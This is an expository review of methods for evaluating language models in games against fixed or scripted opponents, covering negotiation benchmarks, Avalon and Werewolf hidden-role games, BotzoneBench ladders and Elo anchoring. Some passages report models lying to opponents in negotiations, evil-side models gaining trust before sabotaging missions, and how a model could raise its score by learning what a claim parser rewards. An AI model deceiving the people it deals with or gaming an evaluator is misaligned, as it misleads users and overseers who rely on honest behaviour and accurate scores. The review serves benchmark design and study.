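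Tougher rules don't always do better, either. *TERMS-Bench* includes three simple rules that concede 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance with each offer. The toughest obtained 27% of the available gains and the softest 39%. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the Boulware broker got better prices than the conceder but reached a deal in 66% of negotiations, compared with the conceder's 72%. If failed negotiations count as zero, it captured an average of 48% of the price range and the conceder 46%.

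Results also depend on the opponent. *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes a program built for negotiation tournaments, argues that hardliners succeed only by exploiting opponents that concede. Two hardliners who meet will usually get nothing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, prove that in their negotiation games no policy is best against every opponent. For example, in free-text negotiation, one opponent might offer a generous deal only after a particular sentence, and another only after a different one.

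An evaluator can still call an opponent strong by specifying the scenarios, the role it played and the players it has beaten. For measuring adaptation, an opponent's strength may matter less than whether the tested model can earn more by changing its behaviour. The model can sometimes gain more by adapting to a weak opponent with an unusual concession schedule than to a strong one.

### Language models that negotiate with each other

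Most recent negotiation studies use a language model on both sides. Their conversations are richer than any in the freight tournament, but it's harder to tell which side caused the result.

Shah and colleagues had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house, each with a copy of itself. The seller could not go below $225,000 and the buyer could not go above $235,000. People given the same task typically settled on $230,000, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled on $225,000, which gave the buyer all the gains. The buyers generally opened at exactly $225,000. They may have been bargaining hard, or they may have been repeating the seller's limit, which sellers running on three of the four models often revealed early. Testing the buyers against a fixed seller that never reveals its limit would separate these explanations.

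The same study varied both sides' alternatives and deadlines, and found that the models' opening offers and concessions changed little with their bargaining power. The models may have failed to adapt, but the cause is uncertain because the buyer may also behave differently when the seller's position improves. If the opponent followed a fixed rule, the evaluator could change only the tested model's position and repeat the same schedule of concessions.

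With a fixed schedule, an evaluator could also measure how much a concession cost. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a paper on the SocialRL training method, describes an untrained buyer that opened at its target of $209 and accepted the full listing price of $275. If the seller had followed a known rule, the evaluator could have calculated exactly how much of the $66 difference the buyer needed to concede.

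In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied negotiations over a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. Qwen3-235B played both sides, with 100 negotiations in each condition. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average result improved and the seller's got worse. The seller identified the priorities correctly in its written reasoning but tended to concede on them without asking for enough in return. Requiring the models to state what they would give and what they requested in return did not make the final deals more efficient.

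Here a fixed buyer would show how much of the seller's loss came from its own concessions and how much from a buyer that took advantage of them. A price formula couldn't play this buyer, because the deal has ten terms. A rule like MiCRO's ranks complete deals, so it could be used if the evaluator first reduced terms such as the price to a limited set of values.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing adaptation over a series of conversations. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 buyer-seller negotiations and could read the earlier ones. For most of the 49 combinations of prompts, the first player earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five. The researchers take this as evidence that the models failed to improve. That may be right, but both players could read the history, so they could have improved equally and produced the same result. Repeating the 20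 negotiations against an opponent that follows a fixed rule would show whether the model improves.

In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues used a fixed opponent to compare 13 language models on the same 1,800 negotiations, with the same hidden limits and random numbers. All the models except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 93% of possible deals. Their share of the gains varied more, from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini obtained 19%, less than any of the three simple rules.

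The design also isolates the effect of language. The opponent's messages gave useful clues to its stance in some versions but not in matching ones. All 13 models earned less when the clues were useful, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of them. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them brittle. A negotiation between two language models could not have provided this evidence, because a friendlier partner would probably also have changed its prices.

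The models showed little sign of adapting within a negotiation. In each round they estimated the opponent's limit, urgency and stance. Over ten rounds, the error in these estimates stayed level or grew for every frontier model. Better information didn't reliably help. When Claude Opus 4.7 received the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, it closed only 1% of the gap to the best response. These results support the main finding of Cosentino and colleagues, and here the opponent's behaviour can't explain them. The main experiment doesn't test learning between negotiations, because each one starts afresh.

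Even this opponent is only partly under the evaluator's control. GPT-5.2 writes its messages, whose wording affects the results, and OpenAI could change or withdraw that model.

Some findings require an opponent that responds to what the model says. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models negotiate with each other and rated their skill relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rating they set at zero. They also counted lies, as judged by a language model. Gemini 3 Pro lied in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.2 in about 34%, while xAI's models had much lower rates. An opponent that follows a concession rule would let researchers compare how often models lie to the same opponent. But it couldn't show whether models lie less after being caught, because a rule based only on prices can't detect lies.

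## Scripted players in hidden-role discussion games

A seller that follows a price formula can finish a negotiation without understanding anything the buyer says. Playing without understanding the others is much harder in a hidden-role game, where players belong to secret teams and spend most of their time working out who is on which side, or hiding it. These games suit tests of deception because the evaluator knows every player's role and can check who lied.

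### One round of Avalon

Avalon is a version of the board game The Resistance. With five players, three are good and two are evil. The evil players, the Assassin and the Minion, know each other. One good player, Merlin, also knows who is evil, while the other two, the Servants, know only their own role. Good needs three of the five missions to succeed, and evil needs three to fail. If three missions succeed, the Assassin guesses which player is Merlin, and evil wins if the guess is correct. Merlin therefore has to guide the Servants without making his role obvious.

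In each round, a leader proposes a team of two or three players, depending on the mission. The players discuss it and vote openly. If a majority approves, each team member secretly chooses success or failure, though good players must choose success. The mission fails if anyone chooses failure. Everyone learns how many players chose failure, but not who they were. If a majority rejects the team, the next player becomes leader. In *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023), the fifth proposed team goes on the mission without a vote. In the version used in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019), evil wins after five rejections.

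Suppose players 1 and 4 are Servants, 3 is Merlin, 2 is the Assassin and 5 is the Minion. Player 1 leads and proposes a team of players 1 and 2. Players 1, 2 and 5 approve, so the team goes on the mission, and player 2 sabotages it. Player 4 now knows that at least one of players 1 and 2 is evil. In the next discussion, player 2 blames player 1, and player 4 has to decide whom to believe.

### The AvalonBench bots

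AvalonBench is an early test of language models against scripted players in this game. Its bots follow these rules:

| Role | Proposals and votes | On a mission |
|---|---|---|
| Servant | Supports only the teams least likely to contain an evil player, judging by mission results | Chooses success |
| Merlin | Supports only teams without an evil player | Chooses success |
| Minion | Proposes itself and random others; approves any team with an evil player | Sabotages unless the Assassin is also there |
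| Assassin | Same as the Minion | Always sabotages |

Bots with these rules would cast exactly the votes in the round above. At the end, the Assassin bot picks a good player at random, so it finds Merlin a third of the time.

The bots can't speak or understand speech. When a game includes discussion, a language model writes messages for each bot according to its role, but the bot still makes every decision by following its rules, without using the conversation. This is similar to the negotiators that use a formula to set prices and a language model to write their messages.

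Light and colleagues put a language model in one seat and bots in the other four. They compared the results with those of 1,000 games played only by bots.

| Player in the tested seat | Wins as Assassin | Wins as Servant |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-3.5, no discussion | 26.7% | 11.1% |
| GPT-3.5, with discussion | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, with discussion | 30.0% | 13.3% |

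GPT-3.5's lead over the Assassin bot could easily be due to chance, because a win rate of two thirds over 30 games has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. The 40-point gain from discussion is too large to be due to chance, and it can't come from persuasion because nothing GPT-3.5 said could change what the bots did. With discussion, GPT-3.5 won only by naming Merlin, never by sabotage. It named Merlin correctly in 66.7% of its attempts, compared with 8% without discussion.

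Light and colleagues suspect that the messages gave away the players' identities. In one of their examples, the Minion openly praises a team as a good choice for evil. The model being tested also wrote the bots' messages, so GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 faced opponents that followed the same rules but revealed different things in their messages. The two models' results as Assassin therefore can't be compared fairly.

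The Servant results are weaker evidence because the number of games behind them is unclear. The paper reports 30 games for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Llama 2, but 22.2% of 30 and 13.3% of 10 aren't whole numbers.

### Newer models

Both models are now obsolete, and later studies have mostly put language models in the other seats too. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, ran 188 games with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in every seat. In 9 of 12 five-player games at medium or high reasoning effort, the evil players gained trust by letting early missions succeed, then sabotaged later ones. At low effort, they did so in none of the six games in the same experiment and in 27 of 76 other low-effort games. This suggests that more reasoning supports more patient deception, but the good players apparently ran at the same effort, so the evil players may also have been responding to more careful opponents.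 Scripted Servants would have kept the good side's skill constant.

Ellawela also let five agents keep notes over 50 games. The two agents with the best reputations after 20 games appeared on about 46% more approved teams in the remaining games than the two with the worst. All five agents were learning at once, so the figure can't show how much any one of them adapted.

*Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the opponent in Avalon and reported win rates by role. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* includes a leaderboard for Werewolf, a similar game in which villagers vote to eliminate hidden werewolves. Neither set of results can be compared with AvalonBench's, because the opponents are different.

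### When a speech has no effect

Suppose the tested model is player 2 in the round above, with AvalonBench bots in the other seats. Player 4 starts with six possible pairs of evil players. The failed mission rules out only the pair of players 3 and 5, because at least one of players 1 and 2 must be evil. The table shows the probability player 4 assigns to each team having no evil players. The last column is for a modified bot that takes accusations into account.

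| Next team | Model is silent | Model accuses player 1 | Same accusation, modified bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/9 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/9 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/9 |

The original bot will approve any of the last five teams whether the model argues well, says nothing or confesses. If the model's other choices stay the same, so will its win rate. The win rate therefore measures how well the model votes, chooses teams and draws conclusions from what it sees. In AvalonBench, Light and colleagues withheld other players' votes from the model because the bots don't use them.

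A model that could see the votes could easily beat these bots. Merlin never approves a team with an evil player, so player 1's approval in the first round proves that player 1 isn't Merlin. Light and colleagues recognised this weakness and planned to make Merlin's votes partly random.

### Bots that react to claims

A parser could turn each message into a simple claim, such as "player 2 accuses player 1", and pass it to the bot. The modified bot in the table triples the weight of every pair in which the accused is evil and the accuser is good. It then approves only the two teams with the highest probability. Both include player 2, who is the Assassin, so the false accusation gets the Assassin onto the next mission.

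The tripling is arbitrary. Any weight above one would produce the same votes because the bot supports only the top-ranked teams. A bare accusation works as well as a carefully argued one, so a model could raise its score just by learning what the parser rewards, as in the price negotiations.

Serrino and colleagues' DeepRole, an Avalon program trained by playing against itself, shows how a bot can weigh evidence more carefully. It calculates the probability of each of the 60 possible assignments of roles:

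P(roles given history) ∝ P(roles) × C × π₁ × π₂ × π₃ × π₄ × π₅

C is 0 if the history rules out the assignment and 1 otherwise. Each π is the probability that a player with that role would have acted as the observed player did. The Servant bot uses only the first two terms, so it ignores the evidence in votes and proposals. DeepRole did better than human players online, both as a teammate and as an opponent, although it doesn't use language.

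An evaluator could add a term for each claim, based on how often good and evil players make it. Those frequencies would have to come from recorded games, and they might not match the tested model's behaviour. If the model learned which claims the bot treats as evidence that a player is good, it could make them more often when playing evil, and the bot would still treat them the same way.

### Prompted and human opponents

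A prompted opponent can respond to an argument its designer didn't anticipate, but it may also agree too easily. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval* (2026) measured this in debates where one language model tried to persuade another. The listener gave in to one version of the persuader 93.0% of the time, and 77.5% of the time when it was instructed to resist. The paper concludes that evaluators must constrain the listener. This is reasonable, but stricter instructions might have lowered the rate further, so neither percentage measures persuasiveness independently of the listener's prompt.

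Prompted opponents can still serve as a fixed baseline within one study. He et al. had GPT-5-mini read ten games it had played against itself and write a strategy guide. They then gave the guide to one side and left the other side's prompt unchanged. In Werewolves, their version of Werewolf, the werewolves' win rate rose from 37% to 67%. After three further rounds of play and revision, it was 47%, 55% and 50% respectively, so more experience didn't produce steady improvement. Guides for Spyfall and Resistance made little difference.

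Human opponents respond to speech most naturally, but they are expensive and they learn. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) used 44 participants in 15 sessions of two Avalon games each. The researchers alternated the order of the two AI systems because people might play differently in their second game.

### Measuring the conversation itself

Evaluators can also score what the model says, regardless of how the bots respond. *QUACK* (2026) uses the game's logs to reconstruct what each player saw and did, then checks every claim in the discussion against that record. It can flag accusations made without evidence and players whose statements contradict their actions. The method requires detailed logs and reliable extraction of claims, and it can't show whether anyone believed a lie.

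Judging the quality of a speech is harder. *Beyond Survival* (2025) criticises human ratings as subjective and inconsistent. It instead asks models to choose between possible speeches and scores their choices against human play. This makes scoring easier, but it doesn't test whether a model can write a good speech itself.

Lying and detecting lies also need separate scores. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues do this for Werewolf in *WOLF* and describe language models as convincing liars but weak detectors. AvalonBench measures detection by asking each Servant which side every other player is on. With discussion, GPT-3.5 was right 76% of the time, slightly more often than the Servant bot at 72%, but it won far fewer games. It seems to have struggled mainly with using its conclusions to make decisions.

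Recorded games remove the opponents altogether. *AVCORP* (2026) tests whether models can name both evil players at the end of 20 recorded Avalon games. Every model sees the same conversations, but none can ask a question or influence a vote, so the test covers only detection. The results also depend heavily on the prompt. With a short prompt, models trained by reinforcement learning named exactly the right pair in an average of 3.4 games, and models trained on examples did so in 3.1. With more guidance, a longer history and more room to answer, the reinforcement learning models averaged 6.6 and the models trained on examples averaged 8.5.

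### SocialGym and its random player

Six of the 22 games in SocialGym (He et al.) are hidden-role games. Ten language models played one another in its round robin of 4,588 episodes. In team games, one model fills every seat on a side, and each pair of models also plays with the sides swapped.

Separate tests use a scripted player that chooses at random from the legal moves. He et al. fix its rating at 1000 and estimate the models' ratings relative to it. In hidden-role games, the median model is 205 points above it, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.77. In simple-choice games such as rock-paper-scissors, the median lead is only 10 points, an expected score of about 0.51, partly because no strategy can do much better than random play in some of those games.

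Random play also reveals imbalances in the rules. In Chameleon, four Citizens know a secret word and one player, the Chameleon, doesn't. Everyone gives a clue, then discusses and votes. A caught Chameleon can still win by guessing the word. When all five players move at random, the Chameleon's side has a 200-point advantage. All ten models have higher ratings as the Chameleon than as Citizens, but on average their advantage is only 138 points larger than that of random players.

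Resistance is almost balanced under random play, so the gap between GPT-5-mini's ratings, 1296 on the good side and 1076 as a Spy, reflects how it plays. Qwen2.5-3B has the opposite pattern, with 603 on the good side and 1050 as a Spy. A single rating for the game would hide both differences. But random players don't use what they know, so checking balance with them can miss an advantage that appears only when evil players coordinate or good players compare evidence.

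He and colleagues say that ratings based on the random player aren't absolute, because its results depend on the other players and on how it chooses between legal moves. The random player first picks a type of action and then a variant, so if it can pass or make one of nine bids, it passes half the time. If it chose equally among all ten options, it would pass 10% of the time and might be easier or harder to beat.

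He and colleagues check whether the rankings are stable by splitting the episodes for each family of games into random halves, ranking the models on each half and correlating the two rankings. They then adjust the correlation to estimate the reliability of the full set of episodes.

| Game family | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|
| Social strategy | 0.55 |
| Economic | 0.68 |
| Normal-form (simple choices) | 0.89 |
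| Bluffing | 0.90 |
| Hidden-role | 0.94 |

The social strategy and economic families each have only two games in the ratings. In a family with a reliability of 0.55, the two halves correlate at only about 0.38, so small differences between models mean little. The figure of 0.94 supports the hidden-role ranking only for this group of opponents. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against the other models but 37% against GPT-5-mini itself.

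### Secrets and the value of talking

To measure whether models keep secrets, SocialGym also counts the Chameleon games in which Citizens keep the secret word out of their clues. Five of the ten models sometimes gave the word itself as a clue, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in every game. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but they named the word in the later discussion in 70% and 96% of games, usually while explaining why someone's clue was suspicious. In games where no clue contained the word, a caught Chameleon guessed it 63% of the time if a Citizen had named it in discussion and 15% of the time if nobody had.

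The prompt doesn't include a warning that the Chameleon reads the Citizens' messages, although the rules list the Chameleon among the players in the discussion, so some of these leaks may come from misunderstanding the game. In Spyfall, where everyone except the Spy knows a location, six models named the location in 19% to 82% of their games as Non-Spies. The Spy had sometimes already said it, and the range is 11% to 78% if we count only the games in which a Non-Spy said it first.

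Evaluators could use these measures with scripted opponents, because a leak is visible even if no bot exploits it. Measuring persuasion, however, requires listeners who respond. In two of SocialGym's other games, Survivor and Dead Last, players discuss whom to vote out. After a model called for votes against someone, 65% of the other players' votes went to that person, compared with the 24% expected by chance. Some of those players may have already planned to vote that way, so the difference probably overstates the call's effect.

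He and colleagues tested the effect of discussion more directly by replaying games without it, using the same models and roles. In Werewolves, removing discussion raised the werewolves' win rate from 56% to 73%. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of games with discussion and 30% without it. Discussion also gives a model space to reason before voting, so a third version replaced it with private reasoning. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 22% of those games, which is good evidence that they benefited from what other players said. But all the villagers in a game ran on the same model, so the result shows how well GPT-5-mini shares information with copies of itself. It might do less well at convincing other kinds of players.

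## BotzoneBench and the calibration of opponent strength

*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, February 2026) tested language models on eight board and card games in which the players never talk. It therefore provides no direct evidence about social behaviour, but it is useful here because it sets the strength of its fixed opponents by an explicit rule. Most studies of negotiation and hidden-role games have no such rule.

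The opponents come from Botzone, a website where programmers have uploaded about 213,000 game-playing programs, or bots. Five of the games have no hidden information: noughts and crosses, chess, Reversi, Ataxx (a game of spreading across a board) and Gomoku (five in a row). The others are two-player Texas hold'em, Mahjong, and Fight the Landlord, a card game for three in which two players cooperate against the third.

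### How the ladder works

The level 0 bot chooses a legal move at random. Each higher level typically wins 70% to 90% of its games against the level below, a gap of about 147 to 382 Elo points. If the gaps were smaller, a model would need to play many more games to show a difference between levels, and if they were much larger, every model might beat the same level and lose to the next.

Each level has four bots where Botzone has enough of them. Li and colleagues prefer bots built by different methods, such as handwritten rules, search and reinforcement learning, so that a model can't move up a level just by exploiting the weakness of one method.

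A model starts at level 0 and moves up a level if it wins at least 50% of the games that don't end in a draw. If it fails, it stays at that level and receives a progress score of twice its win rate there. A model with a 34% win rate at level 1 scores 68%, which Li and colleagues interpret as closing roughly two thirds of the gap in skill.

That interpretation usually overstates progress. A model as strong as the level below would win 10% to 30% of its games, so its progress score would start at 20% to 60%. At a 34% win rate, the model is about 115 Elo points below the level 1 bots. This puts it 22% of the way up from level 0 if the two levels are 147 points apart, and 70% of the way if they are 382 points apart.

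The model plays each side equally often, because moving first can be an advantage. Every pairing also uses the same 32 random seeds, which determine how the cards are shuffled, so all models face the same deals. This removes only one source of luck, although Li and colleagues say it eliminates luck. The models can still choose moves partly at random, and the 32 deals may happen to suit one style of play.

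### Results and the limits of the levels

The table shows the level at which each of five models stopped in five of the games, with its win rate at that level in brackets. The win rates come from the published game counts because the paper's main table mislabels progress scores as win rates.

| Model | Gomoku | Reversi | Chess | Hold'em | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 3 (16%) | 2 (10%) | 1 (0%) | 2 (47%) | 1 (42%) |
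| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 (31%) | 2 (23%) | 1 (0%) | 2 (36%) | 2 (39%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 (44%) | 1 (37%) | 2 (0%) | 1 (48%) | 2 (32%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 5 (13%) | 4 (38%) | 1 (0%) | Passed all 3 | 4 (25%) |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 3 (38%) | 2 (9%) | 1 (0%) | 1 (48%) | 2 (37%) |

Gemini was clearly the strongest overall, but chess was the main exception. Newer models have replaced all five, so the results are more useful for judging the ladder than for judging current models.

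The same level can represent different relative strengths in different games. Level 5 bots in Ataxx outperform only about a third of the ranked Ataxx bots on Botzone, while level 3 bots in Mahjong outperform about 71% of the ranked Mahjong bots. Gemini stopped at level 5 in Ataxx and level 3 in Mahjong, but its Mahjong opponents ranked higher within their game. Li and colleagues warn against comparing levels across games, and averaging them would be a mistake for the same reason.

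### How many games did each model play?

The BotzoneBench paper gives conflicting figures for the number of games played per pairing of model and bot. Its description of the method gives 32 for the five games without hidden information and 64 for the other three, but the caption of the results table gives 100. The appendix lists 16 or 32 at level 0 and 32 or 64 at higher levels.

The appendix is probably right. Its counts add up to about 5,900 games, fairly close to the paper's reported total of 6,403, whereas 100 games per pairing of model and level would give more than 17,000. Each appendix count also seems to cover a whole level, so where four bots share a level, a model may have played each of them only eight or sixteen times.

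The number of games affects how much to trust a promotion. For a true win rate of 50% and n independent games, the standard error is √(0.25/n). The 95% margin is about ±17 percentage points for 32 games and ±12 for 64. A margin of ±17 points corresponds to about ±125 Elo, nearly as large as the smallest step between levels.

A model with a true win rate of 40% would pass a 32-game test about one time in six, and a 64-game test about one time in fifteen. A model with a true win rate of 60% would fail the 32-game test about one time in eleven, and so never be tested at a higher level. Reducing the margin of error to ±5 percentage points would take about 384 games.

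The hold'em results show how much a model's level can depend on a few games. Against the level 2 bots, Gemini won 32 of 64 matches and DeepSeek won 30. Gemini therefore advanced to level 3, while DeepSeek stayed at level 2. Gemini then won 32 matches, lost 30 and drew two at level 3, which completed the ladder. A difference of two wins in 64 matches is far too small to show that Gemini plays poker better than DeepSeek.

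Gemini's win rate was also nearly the same at all three levels (53%, 50% and 52%), although the level 3 bot's Botzone rating is 543 points higher than the level 1 bot's. With that gap, the level 3 bot should beat the level 1 bot about 96% of the time. DeepSeek won only 8 of its 16 matches against the random player.

The mirrored deals may be part of the reason. If the cards decide most matches, each player wins with the good cards and then loses when the sides swap, which pushes every win rate towards 50%, the threshold for promotion. An evaluator could avoid the problem by comparing how many chips each player wins with the same cards, as duplicate bridge does with points. Mirrored matches also aren't fully independent, so the true margin of error in the card games may be smaller than ±12 points.

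### Floors and ceilings

A test has a floor effect when players of different strength all get the lowest score. BotzoneBench has a floor effect in chess. The percentile ranks of its four chess bots imply that Botzone had only seven ranked bots available. The four bots are rated 986, 1105, 1399 and 1887, so the top two gaps are 294 and 488 points. The highest-rated bot should beat the next one about 94% of the time, which is outside the intended range.

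The larger problem is the gap between the random player and level 1. DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-235B each won all 16 games against the random player and lost all 32 at level 1, so the test can't show which of the four is best. If the games were independent, each model is probably at least 270 points stronger than the random player and at least 400 points weaker than the level 1 bot.

GPT-5.2 did better, with three wins, 28 draws and one loss at level 1. Because the promotion rule ignores draws, the official win rate is 75%, based on four games. If a draw counts as half a win, as it does in Elo, the score is 53%. GPT-5.2 would still advance, but the draws would count as evidence that it was about equal to the bot. It then lost all 32 games at level 2. A player equal to the level 1 bot should have scored about a third of the points there, so the bots' ratings don't predict GPT-5.2's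 results well.

Noughts and crosses limits how much skill a model can show, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Li and colleagues measure performance in that game by draw rate, and Gemini drew every time. They couldn't find enough strong bots for hold'em, so the ladder of opponents stops at level 3 and can't measure improvement beyond that.

### Rating a model against anchors

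A ladder can discard much of the information in a set of games, because it records only a pass or a fail. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) used all the results to estimate an Elo rating. The opponent was Dragon 1, a chess engine with 25 skill levels. Its developers used games on chess.com to put skill 1 at about 250 Elo and each further level 125 points higher. These ratings stay fixed, so each skill level serves as an anchor.

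The next step is to find the rating R at which the model's expected score equals its actual score:

Σ (Sᵢ − Eᵢ(R)) = 0

Sᵢ is the result of game i (1, 0.5 or 0), and Eᵢ(R) is the score that the Elo formula predicts for a player rated R against that opponent.

For example, OpenAI's o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, scored 16.5 points in 27 games against skill 1 and 12.5 in 22 games against skill 2, for a total of 29. The table shows the scores expected at different ratings.

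| Trial rating | Expected against skill 1 (250) | Expected against skill 2 (375) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15.4 | 8.7 | 24.1 |
| 373 | 18.1 | 10.9 | 29.0 |
| 400 | 19.0 | 11.8 | 30.8 |

The initial rating is about 373. Kolasani and colleagues add 35 points because the language models always play black, a slight disadvantage, which brings the final rating to 408. With only 49 games, the 95% margin is about ±100 points.

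*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual method of updating Elo after every game can give different ratings if the same games come in a different order. Fitting all the results together avoids this. With fixed anchors, adding another tested model also does not change the existing ratings. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) instead centres the ratings at 1500 within each group of players, so adding a model can change the others' ratings.

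### When the anchors' ratings are wrong

Anchored ratings can be no more accurate than the ratings of the anchors. Two models played Dragon 1 at each of its first five levels, so their results can be used to check the anchors' ratings. The table gives their scores and the rating that each score implies on its own, before the 35-point correction.

| Engine rating | o3 (low) score | Implied rating | Grok 3 Mini (high) score | Implied rating |
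|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 82% | 511 | 52% | 261 |
| 375 | 73% | 545 | 49% | 365 |
| 500 | 76% | 698 | 41% | 438 |
| 625 | 68% | 757 | 38% | 542 |
| 750 | 72% | 913 | 25% | 559 |

If the engine ratings were right for these opponents, each model's implied ratings would be roughly equal. Instead, they rise by about 400 points for o3 and 300 for Grok. Each figure comes from only 32 to 34 games, but chance is unlikely to produce such a steady rise in both models. The most likely explanation is that the engine's levels are closer together for language models than for people on chess.com. Kolasani and colleagues also counted timeouts as losses, which could have lowered o3's score even against the weakest level.

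The choice of levels therefore affects the result. The reported rating for o3, 758, is based on levels 1 to 5 and level 10. If it were based only on levels 1 and 2, which o4-mini (high) played, it would be about 566, and o3's lead over o4-mini would fall from 350 points to about 160. The published margin of error doesn't account for this, because its formula assumes that the anchors' ratings are correct. Evaluators should use the same anchors for every model, or estimate the anchors' ratings from games against language models.

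Evenly matched opponents also provide more information about a player's rating. The information from one game is proportional to E(1 − E), where E is the expected score, so a game in which one side is expected to score 95% provides about a fifth as much information as an even match (0.0475 versus 0.25). *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), which is about comparing written answers, similarly recommends avoiding the strongest and weakest models as anchors.

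Kolasani and colleagues first tested their models against a player that moves at random. In 30 games, 35 models scored nothing, because they kept giving invalid responses or ran out of turns, while o3 at medium effort won every game. The random player is therefore a good check of whether a model can follow the instructions, but it measures chess skill poorly.

It is unusually easy to build a ladder of opponents in chess because engines have adjustable strength. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets the engine Stockfish to ratings of 1200, 1800 and 2400. However, every level uses the same program, so a model may learn to exploit its particular mistakes. Conversational opponents have no comparable strength setting.

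### What anchored testing costs

Li and colleagues argue that anchored testing is cheaper than a round robin because its cost grows linearly with the number of models, while a round robin's grows quadratically. This is true for large groups, since a ladder with L levels needs at most N × L pairings to test N models, while a round robin needs N(N − 1)/2. A round-robin game also needs two language models, which usually cost far more to run than a bot.

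For 30 models and six levels, the ladder requires at most 180 pairings and the round robin 435. Each round-robin pairing involves two models, so the round robin requires 870 model appearances, compared with at most 180 on the ladder. Adding another model requires at most six new pairings on the ladder and 30 in the round robin. With five models, however, the ladder could need 30 pairings and the round robin only ten. *Mediocrity is the key* recommends comparing all pairs when there are no more than three models and no natural anchor.

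The ladder also compares two models only indirectly. If each plays 64 games against the same bot and wins about half, the 95% margin for the difference between their win rates is about ±17 points, because both rates have sampling error. Evaluators who only want to know which of two models wins should have them play each other.

### When one number isn't enough

A single rating can't describe every set of results. Suppose one bot always plays rock, another always paper and the third always scissors. Each beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three have the same Elo rating, and the formula predicts an even match every time, although the result of every match is certain. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) lists this problem, called intransitivity, among the known limitations of Elo.

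A fixed opponent doesn't remove the problem. A model that has learned to play paper would always beat a bot that plays rock and lose to one that plays scissors, so its measured strength would depend entirely on which bot was the anchor. Using several bots at each level helps, as long as they have different weaknesses. If three of a level's four bots had the same weakness, a model could pass the level by exploiting it.

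*Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports cycles of this kind among language models in five board games. The evidence is fairly weak, because each pair's result came from a best-of-three match, and three equally good models would form a cycle by chance a quarter of the time. *Game Arena* (2026) found no cycles among eight models, and its Elo ranking agreed with rankings based on voting methods. Eight equally good models would avoid cycles by chance less than once in 6,000 attempts, so those models clearly differed in strength. The absence of cycles may not extend to other models or games.

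*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes two alternatives to Elo. One treats each task as a voter that ranks the players, then combines the rankings. The other, Nash averaging, uses game theory to weight the players and tasks, so that adding a near-copy of an existing player doesn't change how the others rank. This would help when a set of opponents includes several similar bots. Both methods still produce a ranking, so evaluators should also publish the results against each opponent.

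An opponent's strength also depends on the task and on its role, as it did for GPT-5-mini in Resistance and for the freight program RL2. For example, a high rating for one of Cai and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors strategies didn't necessarily mean that its pattern was hard to find.

### Is there a single social skill?

In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) tested whether one number can predict results in games that include conversation. Eight language models played 928 games with two to five players. In each round, the players talked in pairs, privately predicted one another's actions and then acted simultaneously. The five games involved forming coalitions, agreeing on a schedule, sharing a limited resource, eliminating rivals, and choosing the highest number that nobody else chose.

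The researchers scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a forecast gives a randomly chosen win a higher chance of winning than a randomly chosen loss. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Information used to predict the result | AUC |
|---|---|
| One rating per model | 0.67 |
| One rating plus an adjustment for each game | 0.69 |
| One to seven separate skills per model | 0.67–0.70 |
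| Measures of behaviour in that game | 0.75 |
| The same measures, weighted separately for each game | 0.82 |

Shoresh and colleagues conclude that a single factor modestly separates the models but doesn't fully determine the results. For example, the lowest-ranked model beat the highest-ranked one about a quarter of the time.

The single rating predicts that figure. GPT-5 came first with 1603 and Mistral Small 3 24B came last with 1420, and a gap of 183 points gives the weaker player an expected score of 26%. The low AUC is also weaker evidence against a single factor than it seems, because the language models are close in strength. Even if every pair met equally often and these ratings were exactly right, the AUC would be only about 0.64. The rating models with several skills did not do much better, which is more relevant and supports the idea of one general factor for this group.

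Even with a general factor, a model's overall rank can differ considerably from its rank in a particular game. GPT-5 was first overall but fourth in the scheduling game, where players had to compromise on a common choice. On average, single-game rankings matched the overall ranking on the order of about 84% of pairs of models. Evaluators interested in one kind of social task should therefore test it directly.

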